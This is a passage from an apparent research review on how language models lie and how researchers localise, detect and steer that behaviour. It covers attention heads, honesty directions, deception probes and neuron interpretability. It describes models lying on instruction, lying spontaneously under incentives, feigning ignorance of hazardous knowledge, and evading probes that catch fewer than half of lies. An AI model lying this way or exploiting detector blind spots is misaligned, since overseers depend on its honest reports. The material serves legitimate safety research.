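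Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, report the opposite for whole neurons. They found a very small set of neurons that are highly active across many tasks and whose removal makes a model collapse. Training only these neurons matched or beat full fine-tuning and better preserved the model's other abilities. The results may differ because a neuron has thousands of weights that can change together, while training isolated weights disturbs values that the rest of the network relies on. Neither experiment concerns honesty, but together they show that researchers can't predict from an importance score whether training the selected part will help. Researchers who edit weights for honesty would need to train an equal number of random weights of the same kind and compare the results.

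## Deliberate lying: evidence from attention heads and activation directions

To study lying, researchers need questions that a model normally answers correctly and a reason for it to answer differently. Without both, a wrong answer or an unanswerable question cannot show whether the model is lying. A model with no information about when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened can invent a year, but it has no right answer to withhold. The tests behind Li and colleagues' truth neurons and Shi and colleagues' probes for unanswerable questions gave the model no reason to answer differently. Studies that do give a reason mostly examine attention heads, or directions in the residual stream, rather than neurons.

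### Instructed lies in Llama 2

In 2023, Campbell and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 2 70B whether easy statements were true or false, using system prompts that told it either to be honest or to lie. They kept only statements that the 7B version judged correctly with a probability above 0.85. On scientific facts, the 70B model was right 96.2% of the time when told to be honest and 4.4% of the time when told to lie. The model must have used information about which answer was right, because guesses would not be wrong so consistently.

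When prompted to lie, the model tended to begin its reply with "False" whatever the statement was, so the researchers wrote the opening words of the reply themselves and had the model add only "True" or "False".

Campbell and colleagues then trained probes on each attention head's output to separate true statements from false ones. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, accuracy on lying runs fell as low as 10%, which means some probes labelled most true statements false and most false ones true. They suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result around layers 19–23.

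Patching also implicated the same layers. Copying the output of every head in layers 19–23 from the honest run into the lying run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. The researchers then left one head at a time out of the patch, using 50 examples. Accuracy fell when the omitted head was one of only 46, or 0.9% of the heads in the model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no patch and with a patch of only those 46 heads.

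| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, 46 heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2 | 4.4 | 83.0 |
| Cities | 83.9 | 4.5 | 68.8 |
| Companies | 98.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 |
| Animals | 89.9 | 5.1 | 63.5 |
| Inventions | 81.1 | 19.7 | 40.2 |
| Chemical elements | 64.8 | 15.1 | 46.0 |

The researchers had chosen the heads using only scientific facts, so the results on other topics are impressive, although accuracy on two of them stayed below 50%. With a different lying prompt and opening words, patching raised accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. Patching activations from the lying run into the honest run cut accuracy on scientific facts to 19.5%.

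Patching the 46 heads is therefore enough to restore many honest answers, but it is less clear what information the heads carry. The patch comes from a run in which the model was about to give the right answer, so it may only copy over the word "True" or "False". Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal they found could concern truth, intent or just the answer words.

### Silencing heads in Llama 3.1

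Silencing avoids this problem because it copies nothing from an honest run. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, the researchers silenced parts of Llama 3.1 8B while it lied. They measured both lying and hallucination by how unlikely a correct answer was, but the prompt for lying gave the model a reason to lie. To separate the two when choosing heads, they used questions on which the model's probability of hallucinating was below 0.1 and its probability of lying was above 0.9.

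Chat software inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. The researchers examined these tokens with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream partway through the network to see which word the model would predict at that point. When they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia, the late layers predicted "Canberra" at the question mark, but "New York", "Sydney" or "Perth" at one of the formatting tokens. The model finally answered "Melbourne".

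Silencing the MLP layers at the formatting tokens, five at a time, disrupted lying most in layers 1–15, and the model often told the truth instead. Blocking attention showed that information about the subject ("Australia") reached the formatting tokens at around layer 10, and information about the instruction ("lie") reached them at around layers 11–12. The result then passed to the last token before the reply at around layer 13.

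The same interventions had little effect when the model was telling the truth, and the researchers conclude that the model uses the formatting tokens specifically for lying. But telling the truth is also an easier task, since the model doesn't have to combine the question with an unusual instruction. A better comparison would be to ask the model for the capital of a neighbouring country, which also changes the answer but involves no deception.

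The researchers chose heads one at a time, starting with the one whose silencing reduced lying most, then adding the one that reduced it most when silenced along with the first, and so on. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to about the level of hallucination. In a longer example, the model was told to lie and described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads silenced, it correctly named him as the founder of Amazon, despite the instruction to lie.

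The model must therefore already have had the correct answer available, but the heads may not produce the lie. They might instead pass on the instruction to lie, in which case silencing them would make the model ignore it and answer normally. Heads that affect lying also aren't always specific to it. In a small study posted online, *Uncovering Unfaithful CoT in Deceptive Models*, silencing three "deceptive heads" reduced the probability of lying by about 29% and the probability of telling the truth by about 34%.

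### How to compute an honesty direction

Silencing a head switches it off completely, whereas researchers can use a direction to change a behaviour by degrees and also to detect it. The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. A model's activations are (3, 5) and (5, 5) in two honest replies, and (0, 1) and (2, 1) in two lies. The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the honesty direction is

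(4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

Subtracting the lying average, (1, 1), from the honest average, (4, 5), gives (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a vector of length 1, v = (0.6, 0.8). To score a new activation, a researcher multiplies it by v entry by entry and adds up the results. The honest average scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4 and the lying average scores 1.4. An activation of (2, 2) scores 2.8, which is closer to the lying average's score. To steer the model towards honesty, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs. Adding 3v to (2, 2) gives (3.8, 4.4), which scores 5.8.

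A truth direction comes from the same calculation with true and false statements in place of honest replies and lies.

One direction can depend on thousands of neurons. Neuron j adds z_j d_j to the stream, so it adds z_j (v · d_j) to the score. In the example, a neuron with output column (4, −3) adds nothing to the score, however active it is, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, few columns are exactly at right angles to v, so almost every active neuron changes the score. More than 200,000 neurons have written to the stream by the end of layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. If 5,000 of them each added 0.001 to the score, they would add 5 in total, but silencing any ten of those 5,000 would lower the score by only 0.01. A few neurons could also supply most of the score, and the direction alone doesn't show whether they do.

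A model can have many directions that separate deceptive arguments from honest ones. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found such a direction, removed it from the activations and searched again. They found 20 directions in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger models.

A truth direction can also change from layer to layer. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) computed it separately for honest and lying runs of Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers, at right angles in the middle layers and almost opposite by the later ones, much like the reversal in Llama 2. Sycophancy produced the same pattern, but hallucination did not. The pattern also appeared when the task was to identify whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint, which involves no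 falsehood. The reversal may therefore be a general way of changing an answer to suit the task rather than a sign of deceit.

### Steering a salesperson towards honesty

*Can LLMs Lie?* derives its direction from 200 pairs of prompts, each pair with one prompt asking for a lie and one asking for the truth. It uses principal component analysis to find the main axis along which the differences in activations lie, rather than averaging those differences. Steering along this direction in layers 10–15 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the prompt told the model to lie, and steering the opposite way reduced the share to zero.

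They also tested whether a model would lie without being told to. One model played a salesperson who knew a product's faults, and another played a buyer who had heard a rumour about one of them. One product was a bicycle helmet that caused severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. When a buyer with sensitive skin asked about it, the unsteered salesperson reassured the buyer and admitted the 5% figure only in its next reply. The steered salesperson warned the buyer immediately, although it later tried to turn the conversation back to the helmet's benefits.

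One judge scored each conversation for honesty out of ten, and another gave the product a sales score using only what the salesperson had said. The sales score measures how good the product sounded, not whether anyone would have bought it. In the helmet example, steering raised the honesty score from 4 to 7 and the sales score from 3 to 4. More often, greater honesty lowered the sales score. But for the same level of honesty, steering generally lowered the sales score less than giving the salesperson a different personality did.

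Steering towards honesty slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU, from 61.3% to 59.7% at the strength that produced 60% honesty. Steering half as strongly towards lying lowered it to 57.1%. The researchers suggest that lying may share neurons with creative or hypothetical thinking, but they did not test individual neurons. Accuracy fell with steering in either direction, so the steering may simply have disrupted the model.

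### Detecting lies in larger models

The most demanding tests of deception probes use several kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that the models themselves produced. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on others. In six of the 30 transfers between datasets, they did worse than guessing.

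The hardest lies to detect were denials of knowledge, in which the model said it did not know the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests had shown that it did. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on these lies, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive. A similar probe at a later layer scored 0.936, but it detected none of the 139 lies when its cutoff was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

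Al Zami and colleagues tried two other directions, each the difference between two averages of the model's activations. For the persona direction, the averages come from the model playing deceptive characters and playing honest ones. For the knowledge direction, they come from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same "I do not know". The table gives AUROCs, and its last three columns compare lies with honest denials in the same words. The final column gives the score that 97.5% of random directions did not exceed.

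| Model | Benchmark's probe, all lies | Persona direction, all lies | Best persona direction, same words | Knowledge direction, same words | Random directions, same words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.682 | 0.899 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.530 | 0.441 | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.570 | 0.762 | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.527 | 0.900 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

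The persona direction beat the benchmark's probe in three models but was worse than guessing in Qwen. Much of its success at detecting lies that deny knowledge seems to come from their wording. In Llama, checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 on those lies, without using any activations. When lies and honest denials had the same words, persona directions clearly beat the random limit only in Mistral. The knowledge direction did better in three models, though only narrowly in Qwen. The Gemma comparison provides little evidence because it has just 34 lies and matches only the opening sentence.

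None of the detectors would be a reliable alarm. With cutoffs that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset, the best detector caught 47% of the lies.

*Rift* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A probe trained on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in four other languages, and transfer between lies told in role-play and lies told in a bluffing game averaged 0.873. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all the lies were told on instruction.

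*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to tell with lies it told spontaneously when a scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for instructed and spontaneous inventions had a cosine of 0.52, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The two kinds of lie therefore have something in common but are far from identical. A probe trained on spontaneous lies classified 98% of instructed examples correctly, while the best transfer the other way reached 89%. A classifier trained on instructed examples to distinguish invention, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of spontaneous inventions.

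### Good detectors can be poor controls

Steering can make large models considerably more honest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three steering methods raised the honesty of Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The gains were smaller in situations less like those used to find the directions. Spreading the steering over many layers also helps. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025), steering with a bell-shaped schedule across layers outperformed steering at a single layer in six of seven models.

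But the direction that best detects lies may not be the best one to steer with. Luikham found that directions from the last token of the prompt worked best for steering, even though a probe at that token could barely detect spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). Steering with these directions turned 97% of spontaneous inventions honest when they came from instructed lies and 86% when they came from spontaneous lies, compared with 35% for random directions. The first two percentages match 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

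*The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that the directions that best detected lies in an AI agent's reports did not reduce lying. A separate honesty direction reduced it from 67% to 45%, but did not work on continued tasks. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and Chawla (2025) steered more than 100 sparse-autoencoder features with labels related to deception and failed to prevent strategic lying. However, Glover reports in *Caught and Corrected* that one direction can both detect and reduce lying. It detected self-chosen deception with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 in four models of up to 70 billion parameters, and steering along it made them more truthful even when the prompt told them to keep lying.

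### Do attention heads carry the lie or create it?

Attention heads move information between tokens, so the heads in these studies may only deliver an instruction to the parts of the model that create the lie. But a head also multiplies what it reads by learned matrices, which can reverse a vector, so heads alone may be enough to produce a lie about a true/false question. For example, if the residual stream has a value of 3 along the truth direction and a head adds −6, the result is −3, which changes "true" to "false".

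An experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the idea that heads deliver the instruction to lie, even for true/false questions. They replaced head activations in honest runs with average activations from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the change in the model's answers and the reversal of the truth direction, while replacing random heads had almost no effect. If the average covered both true and false statements, it couldn't contain the answer to any particular one. The heads must then have supplied something common to all the lying runs, such as the instruction, and later parts of the model must have applied it to the statement.

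Open-ended questions give another reason to think that the attention heads deliver the instruction to lie and other layers construct the lie. To replace "Canberra" with "Melbourne", the model has to come up with a plausible alternative, and in *Can LLMs Lie?* silencing MLP layers disrupted this too. The position of the heads in Llama 2 is less decisive evidence. Campbell and colleagues found that attention layers before layer 40 contributed little directly to the scores for "True" and "False", so the heads in layers 19–23 must act through later layers. Those layers might construct the lie, or they might only turn an already reversed answer into a word.

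Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that many of the attention heads that matter for sycophancy also matter for judging whether a statement is false. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy almost unchanged. The heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which other parts of the model may or may not use. Sycophancy fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 70B to 3.5% in Llama 3.3 70B, while the overlap between the two sets of heads barely changed. In these larger models, the shared heads were sufficient to change the behaviour but not necessary for it.

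Lies that arise from incentives may involve more heads. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in situations such as selling a faulty car or bluffing at cards, without telling them to deceive. Patching a set of heads chosen in one situation reduced deception in the others. Each set contained less than 10% of the model's heads, which could be about 100 heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

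Researchers could test the two readings by copying head outputs from a lying run into an honest one while keeping the output of every later MLP layer as it was in the honest run. If the model still lied, the attention heads would be enough to produce the lie. If it told the truth, the lie would depend on the MLP layers, and therefore on their neurons.

### The missing test of individual neurons

No published study seems to have silenced or amplified individual MLP neurons while a model told a deliberate lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* silenced five whole MLP layers at a time, or about 72,000 neurons. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) includes a "neuron-by-neuron" analysis, but its neurons are sparse-autoencoder features, each of which can combine many neurons. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) also studies features, taken from the MLP layers of DistilGPT-2, a tiny model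 with 82 million parameters.

This gap limits any claim that a few neurons control honesty, because deliberate lying is the clearest case of dishonesty. H-Neurons and truth neurons might affect it, but nobody has shown that they do. To test this directly, researchers could start with questions that a model reliably answers correctly and rank neurons by how much their contribution to an honesty direction changes when the model lies. They could then silence the highest-ranked neurons and compare the effect with that of silencing other neurons whose outputs are equally large. They would also need to test the same neurons when the user asks the model to swap the labels "True" and "False", which changes the answer without deceiving anyone.

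## Whether a single neuron has a single meaning

Silencing individual neurons while a model lies would be more informative if each neuron had one meaning. If silencing a neuron stopped the lie, but the neuron also responded to recipes and French verbs, nobody could say which of its roles had mattered. For years, most researchers who study the inside of neural networks thought that many neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In 2026, several groups argued that neurons have much clearer meanings than researchers had thought.

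### Three features in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is about cats. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to keep track of cats, cars and poetry. It can give each topic its own pair of activations, so that the three form directions 120 degrees apart:

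cats = (1, 0)

cars = (−0.5, 0.87)

poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

When the text is about cars, the two activations are −0.5 and 0.87. A later layer can recover the topic by multiplying these activations by the matching entries of each topic's vector and adding the products. This gives 1 for cars and about −0.5 for each of the other topics. If the later layer sets negative results to zero, only the result for cars is above zero.

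The scheme fails when topics occur together. In a text about cats and cars, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two topics appears only half as strong as it should. If all three topics are present, the activations cancel out, as if none were present. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely coincide. If each topic independently appears on 1% of tokens, about 1% of the tokens with any topic have more than one. If each independently appears on half of all tokens, 57% do.

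Neither neuron in this example has a single meaning. One responds to all three topics, and the other to cars and poetry.

However, neurons can give mixed responses without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists other possible causes, including features that are at right angles to each other but do not line up with individual neurons. If the cat feature were (0.71, 0.71) and the car feature (0.71, −0.71), both neurons would respond to both topics, but the layer would hold only two features in two neurons, and its activations would always distinguish them.

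Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition is more necessary in the stream. In BERT, for instance, nearly 37,000 neurons write to only 768 dimensions. Another reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between features.

### The interpretability illusion

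To find out what a neuron means, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. The result depends on which texts they search. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 on the names of ships, 7 on dates and 6 on surnames. In a collection of naval history, the top passages will all mention ships. In medical records that mention no ships, the top passages will all contain dates. Researchers who searched only one of these collections would find a single meaning and have no reason to doubt it.

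In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in BERT and called it an interpretability illusion. It applies to honesty neurons too. A neuron whose activity means "false answer" on trivia questions may mean something else on legal ones, which could partly explain why Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors transferred so poorly.

### How sparse autoencoders separate features

Sparse autoencoders, which O'Brien and colleagues used to look for sycophancy, are meant to undo superposition. An autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations, f, and then uses f to rebuild x. A standard version is

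f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec f + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are learned constants, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder might learn the vectors for cats, cars and poetry as its three columns. It could then write (−0.5, 0.87) either as 1 of cars or as 0.5 of cats, 1.5 of cars and 0.5 of poetry. Both are exact, but the penalty is λ for cars alone and 2.5λ for the mixture, so training favours the simpler description.

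Autoencoders became the usual alternative to neurons partly because neurons scored poorly in early tests of interpretability. When Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project in the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic later scaled up its autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Researchers also developed transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate an MLP layer's full computation from input to output.

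Researchers who use these tools study an imperfect copy of the model. The features do not explain whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, and they can themselves be polysemantic.

### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned features are necessary. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, which are small sets of connected units that account for a behaviour. The main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers", it should prefer "like" to "likes". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences to find each circuit and 40 to test it.

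Let m be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution to m with a method called RelP:

(activation on the original sentence − activation on the changed sentence) × slope of m

If changing "parents" to "parent" lowers a neuron's activation from 1.5 to 0.5, and the slope is 0.2, the neuron's attribution is 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2. RelP computes the slope by treating the nonlinear parts of the model as constants, fixed at their values for that sentence. This takes one backward pass through the model, whereas integrated gradients took ten. RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as gated neurons do, because it would otherwise count the product twice.

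The researchers kept the neurons with the highest attributions and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average over the dataset. They then calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the unaltered model and m_none from a run with every neuron set to its average. If m is 5 in the full model, 1 with all neurons averaged and 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but averages the circuit's neurons and leaves the others intact. Despite its name, it should be close to 0. If the model had a backup elsewhere, m would stay high after the loss of the circuit, and so would completeness. This makes it a useful check for the redundant pathways that can make a neuron look dispensable.

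Circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful and complete, where a neuron that mattered at two token positions counted twice. Circuits built from autoencoder features had to be about as large to do equally well. Results in two Gemma 2 models were similar.

Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured coordinates of the MLP layer's output, after W_down, rather than the hidden units before W_down. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of output coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of hidden units.

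Still, 200 neurons is a lot for choosing between "is" and "are". Niu and colleagues found a single plural neuron in BERT, but silencing it seldom changed which word BERT rated more likely. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections between the top 1,000 neurons for this task to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

The researchers also asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 whose automated descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top prediction.

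By scaling one neuron in the "say a capital" group, the researchers could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can have a clear function. But they chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so these neurons don't show how clear the other 234 are.

### How many neurons have one job

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, audited Qwen3 32B in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

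A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, and a gated neuron's two signs need to be interpreted separately. The neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is σ(g) × u. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g in most current models. If g is 3, a u of 2 gives an activation of about 6, and a u of −2 gives about −6. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) point out in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that strong positive and strong negative activations come from input directions nearly at right angles to each other. The two signs also push the residual stream in opposite directions. A researcher who mixes the signs together may see two unrelated meanings where each sign has only one.

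Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had combined unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained the type of image model that supplied the famous early examples, using a more modern architecture but the same size and training data. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

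Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and the 90% figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on which activations the auditor ignores as too weak and what the auditor counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could count as one job or several.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more measurable evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. AI agents wrote a description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

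In a harder test, the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic, with several important roles. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether these techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

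### What a neuron adds to the stream

A neuron can respond to varied inputs and still have a consistent effect, because its output vector, a column of W_down, stays the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examine what neurons contribute as well as what activates them in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They interpret each neuron's output vector with a tool called the J-lens, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

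One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security and scripture, but its output in both cases is the same name.

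Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The share of neurons that are polysemantic could be higher, because a neuron that served one purpose in one context and a different purpose in another could pass their test both times. The result also doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, which is a share of neuron poles rather than of cases.

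A neuron whose function is known is also not necessarily the best tool for a practical task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

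### Where learned features still do better

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the features of 13 published transcoders. Many of these features were near-copies of a single neuron, with input and output weights that closely matched the neuron's. These near-copies were rare in early layers but accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers.

The copies were also the most reproducible features. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed within each pair. Two transcoders with about 32,000 features each shared 9,800 features, of which 7,600 were copies of neurons. Two with a million features each shared only 22,000. Many of a transcoder's features therefore depend on its random seed, much as the choice among correlated H-Neurons depends on the sample of questions.

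But learned features did better on several tests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacing an MLP layer without changing the model's predictions | Neurons did better, after training a small correction |
| Rebuilding the layer's exact output | Transcoders did better |
| Detecting specific two-word phrases | Transcoders did better |
| Consistent meaning among the strongest activations | About equal |
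| Consistent meaning across the whole range of activations | Transcoders did better |

The difference was largest for two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 phrases, chose the best transcoder feature or neuron for each, and checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the phrase. The passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases when they used features, and in almost none when they used neurons. The last two rows of the table also help explain why researchers disagree about neurons. Those who look only at the strongest activations see units that seem closer to having a single meaning than those who look at the whole range.

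The colour red is a real example of a concept shared among neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three active polysemantic neurons in layer 22, but no neuron for red alone. The transcoder's features each combined two to four neurons, and some of these features did represent only red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features, since the transcoder may have found a combination that is convenient for people but plays no separate role in the model.

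### Clear neurons and broad behaviours

Even if nearly every neuron had one clear meaning, a behaviour could still depend on thousands of them. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Honesty is much broader than one fact. A model that reliably admits ignorance has to do so on subjects as different as bridges, medicines and court cases, and it may use different neurons to judge what it knows about each.

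Models also use many neurons on an ordinary token. Tigges and colleagues found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's expert layers raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) used the same 2.9% limit to measure how many neurons 23 open models need. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. Gao and colleagues found about 240 H-Neurons in that largest model. Most of the 286,000 presumably have nothing to do with honesty, but the comparison shows how much of the model's normal work happens outside the H-Neurons.

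A neuron may also have a clear meaning that is unsuited to controlling honesty. Liu and colleagues' sycophancy neurons have a simple function, shifting the model between "Yes" and "No", but silencing them strengthened one kind of honest reply and weakened another.

If neurons are as easy to interpret as the recent studies suggest, researchers could check what the H-Neurons do by examining the words each one promotes. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good start because it has only about nine H-Neurons, and Shone and Dunlap have already interpreted neurons in its chat version. If the nine turned out to promote common surnames and plausible years, they would be neurons for typical guesses. They could then predict false answers well without controlling whether the model outputs a guess or "I don't know".

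## What localisation shows about separate modules in a model

A neuron with one clear meaning can still contribute to many abilities. For example, a neuron that makes a model more likely to say "No" might help it correct a user, solve a logic puzzle and turn down a request. A developer could therefore repair honesty without side effects only if honesty relied on separate modules, meaning parts that someone can change without changing the model's other abilities. If admitting ignorance had its own module, a developer could strengthen it without changing the model's arithmetic or grammar.

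### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists test for modules in the brain by looking for a double dissociation, which Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call the gold standard. One injury harms the first ability and spares the second, and a different injury does the reverse. With two sets of neurons in a language model, an ideal result would look like this:

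| Neurons silenced | Accuracy on ability 1 | Accuracy on ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Set A | 40% | 80% |
| Set B | 80% | 40% |

The result for set A alone would not be enough, because ability 1 might be more fragile. Suppose set A serves every task, and silencing it makes all the model's calculations slightly less precise. The model might still name capital cities correctly, because it strongly favours the right answer, but fail at three-digit multiplication. A researcher who tested only these two tasks might conclude that set A consists of multiplication neurons. But if multiplication were only more fragile, silencing any set of neurons that impaired the naming of capital cities would also impair multiplication. Finding a set B that impaired the naming of capital cities and spared multiplication would rule that explanation out.

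Liu and colleagues' study of sycophancy provides only half of this pattern. Its sycophancy neurons could serve as set A, but it had no set B, because silencing the neurons chosen for factual recall barely affected recall.

### Neurons for particular languages

Languages are convenient for this kind of test because researchers can ask the same question in each one. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, recorded how often each neuron in Llama 2 was active on text in seven languages. They scaled the seven rates to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy:

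−Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share for language k. With only two languages, a neuron active on 45% of French tokens and 5% of Chinese ones would have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. A neuron equally active in both would have an entropy of 0.69. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, about 23,000 in the 70B model, after excluding those that were seldom active in any language. They then silenced the neurons for one language at a time and had GPT-4 rate the model's replies from 1 to 10.

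| Neurons silenced | Chinese replies | French replies | Spanish replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Chinese and French show a double dissociation, though only by degree. Silencing the Chinese neurons lowered the Chinese score by 1.84 points and the French score by 0.63, while silencing the French neurons lowered the French score by 1.69 and the Chinese score by 0.61. French and Spanish do not show a double dissociation, because silencing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score slightly more than the Spanish score.

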